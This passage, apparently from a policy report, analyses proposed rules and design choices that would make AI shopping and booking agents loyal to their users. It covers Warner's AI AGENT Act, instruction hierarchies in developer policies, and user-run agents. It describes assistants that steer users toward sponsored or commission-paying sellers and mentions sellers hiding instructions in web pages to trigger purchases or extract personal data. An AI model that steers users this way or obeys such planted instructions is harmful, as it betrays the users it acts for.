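The most ambitious American proposal is the AI AGENT Act. Law professor Ellen Goodman described it as the first draft federal law aimed squarely at the power of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. Senator Mark Warner published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, as part of a package his office set out in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Two days later, the same committee received a bipartisan bill on transparency and consumer protection for chatbots, listed in LegiScan's *US SB5117* (2026).

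Warner's bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would let people send an assistant of their choice to shop or manage accounts on large platforms, which the June text defines as those with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. In return, the assistant's provider would register with the FTC and accept duties that no contract or consent form could waive. The assistant could not manage a user's purchases in ways that foreseeably harmed her or went against her reasonable expectations. It could not use her data for advertising, profiling, sale or "any other secondary commercial purpose", but its provider could charge her a fee.

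The ban on waivers is the biggest difference from the Stanford brief, which would let an informed user agree to advertising or training. The ban would stop a company from getting consent through a preselected option, as Anthropic did for training in 2025. It would also stop someone who can't afford a fee from knowingly exchanging data for a free shopping assistant. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. If so, a rule about conduct would also change how providers are paid.

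Some of the June draft's wording on conflicts of interest is weak. It forbids conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but defines a custodial user agent as software. Software gains nothing from a commission, so the clause would work only if courts read it to include the provider. The clause also requires a detriment, so it would again be necessary to prove that the traveller could have done better. The draft requires records of the assistant's actions, available to the user on request. These would show that the assistant booked the $560 flight, but might not show that it had also found one for $300.

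The draft would let independent bodies certify that a provider met its duties, and the FTC would then presume that it did. The draft bars certifiers that get most of their revenue from a single provider, but five providers could still each supply a fifth of a certifier's revenue. On the other hand, the FTC would count each affected user separately when setting fines, so the fines could be large enough to deter violations that are unlikely to be discovered.

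The proposals would protect the traveller in quite different situations. The table applies each one's stated scope to her case.

| Proposal | She asks once for advice and books the flight herself | She relies on one assistant for months | An assistant books the flight for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | No | Only for tasks it carries out | Not at first, since travel comes after health and finance |
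| *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* | Probably not | Yes | Only as part of longer use |
| Open Markets Institute | Perhaps, if it does a travel agent's job | Perhaps | Yes |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Probably not | Only when it deals with a large platform for her | Yes, on a large platform |

None of the four clearly covers a single biased recommendation, which is the form of steering with the most experimental evidence behind it.

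### Whose instructions the model follows

The companies that develop models could address biased recommendations without waiting for a law, because they decide what a model does when the deploying company and the user want different things. According to Riedl and Desai, the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published policy, the Model Spec, says a model should obey the platform first, then the developer who builds on it, then the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop has told its assistant not to bring up other stores, and a customer asks whether it can sell her a competitor's product. OpenAI approves of a reply that says no and offers to describe the shop's similar products.

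That reply is fine for a shop assistant. Riedl and Desai worry that the same ranking would apply to an assistant that is supposed to shop for the user, and that the company deploying it could then secretly instruct it to favour certain sellers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also generally gives the deploying company's instructions more weight than the user's. That company may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. People could disagree about whether an extra $260 for a flight goes against a user's basic interests.

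Developers now commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai would add loyalty, and would have an assistant tell sellers that it is acting for someone. Their article *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* uses an example to explain why helpfulness isn't enough. A user asks for a record player under $450, and the assistant buys one for $350 when another shop sells the identical model for $300. She gets what she asked for within her budget and may never know that she overpaid. Riedl and Desai count this as disloyal if the first shop paid a commission, or if the assistant preferred that shop because its stand against animal cruelty matched values from the model's training. The Stanford brief, by contrast, focuses on commercial ties.

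Always ranking the user above the deploying company would cause other problems, because the present order also lets companies block defamatory or unlawful requests. The article therefore suggests varying the ranking with the kind of conflict. For instance, a developer could let a shop limit its assistant to the shop's own products but require any assistant that compares sellers to disclose a commission. If a few developers made such a change, it would reach every company that uses their models.

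One developer would struggle to make the change alone, because a booking company that wants more commissions can switch to a more compliant model. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* proposes an incentive for developers, a "safe harbour" law that would protect companies from liability if their systems passed rigorous tests for conflicts of interest. Riedl and Desai point to eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety although no law required it to help brands police counterfeits. These efforts helped it win a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany.

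The eBay case shows that a company will pay for protections that reduce its legal risk. But brands can spot fake goods and complain, while users rarely know when an assistant has steered them. A safe harbour would therefore depend almost entirely on the quality of the tests, which would have to cover the product people actually use, including its system prompt and the questions it asks users.

### Assistants that users choose or run

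If models give priority to the system prompt, a user can protect herself by using an assistant whose system prompt she or someone she trusts wrote. *The Coasean Singularity?* compares a "bring-your-own" agent, which a user takes from site to site, with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends her as a bowling alley lends shoes. Her own agent can compare rival platforms and keep her preferences private. But it takes effort or money to maintain, and the platform can slow it down, withhold data from it or block it.

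Platforms have already moved to block other companies' AI agents. In March 2026 a US judge ordered Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon, in a preliminary ruling under an anti-hacking law. Amazon had accused Perplexity of disguising the agent's activity as a person's browsing. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing what is using its site, but it also has its own shopping assistant and earns money from sellers who advertise. Warner's bill tries to separate the security interest from the commercial one. A platform would have to admit registered agents on fair terms, but it could set security standards and exclude an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud. The June draft also treats a person who runs her own assistant as a provider, so she would have to register with the FTC too.

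*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* describes what else assistants would need in order to serve only their users. They could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that she could see and control what they did with her data. This requires capable models that no platform can withdraw, and the paper recommends that governments help pay for these models and the computing to run them. Agents would also need credentials that identify who is responsible for them, shared standards for communicating, and clearing houses that guard against fraud and collusion between agents.

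The paper acknowledges several objections. Large companies' assistants are likely to be more convenient, and hundreds of millions of people already use those companies' chatbots even though alternatives exist. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have mostly failed. A company that begins by selling a loyal assistant also faces the same temptations as any other provider, and may later start taking money from sellers. In response, the paper argues that AI agents can make it easier to leave a platform, for instance by collecting posts from several social networks in one place, and that even a partial shift towards loyal assistants would help.

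The best evidence for this approach is indirect. In the flight tests, most models followed a suggestion in the system prompt, and a single sentence from the user cut sponsored recommendations from about half to a few percent. A user who writes the system prompt herself should do at least as well. Assistants with no sponsor have even tended to penalise products marked as sponsored. But those tests measured what models recommend from a given list, and a platform may leave options off that list.

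Sellers would adapt too. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to direct their persuasion at the software once they can no longer reach the shopper, and some will hide instructions in their web pages to trigger purchases or extract personal information. An assistant that takes no money from airlines can still book the $560 flight if the airline's website misleads it.
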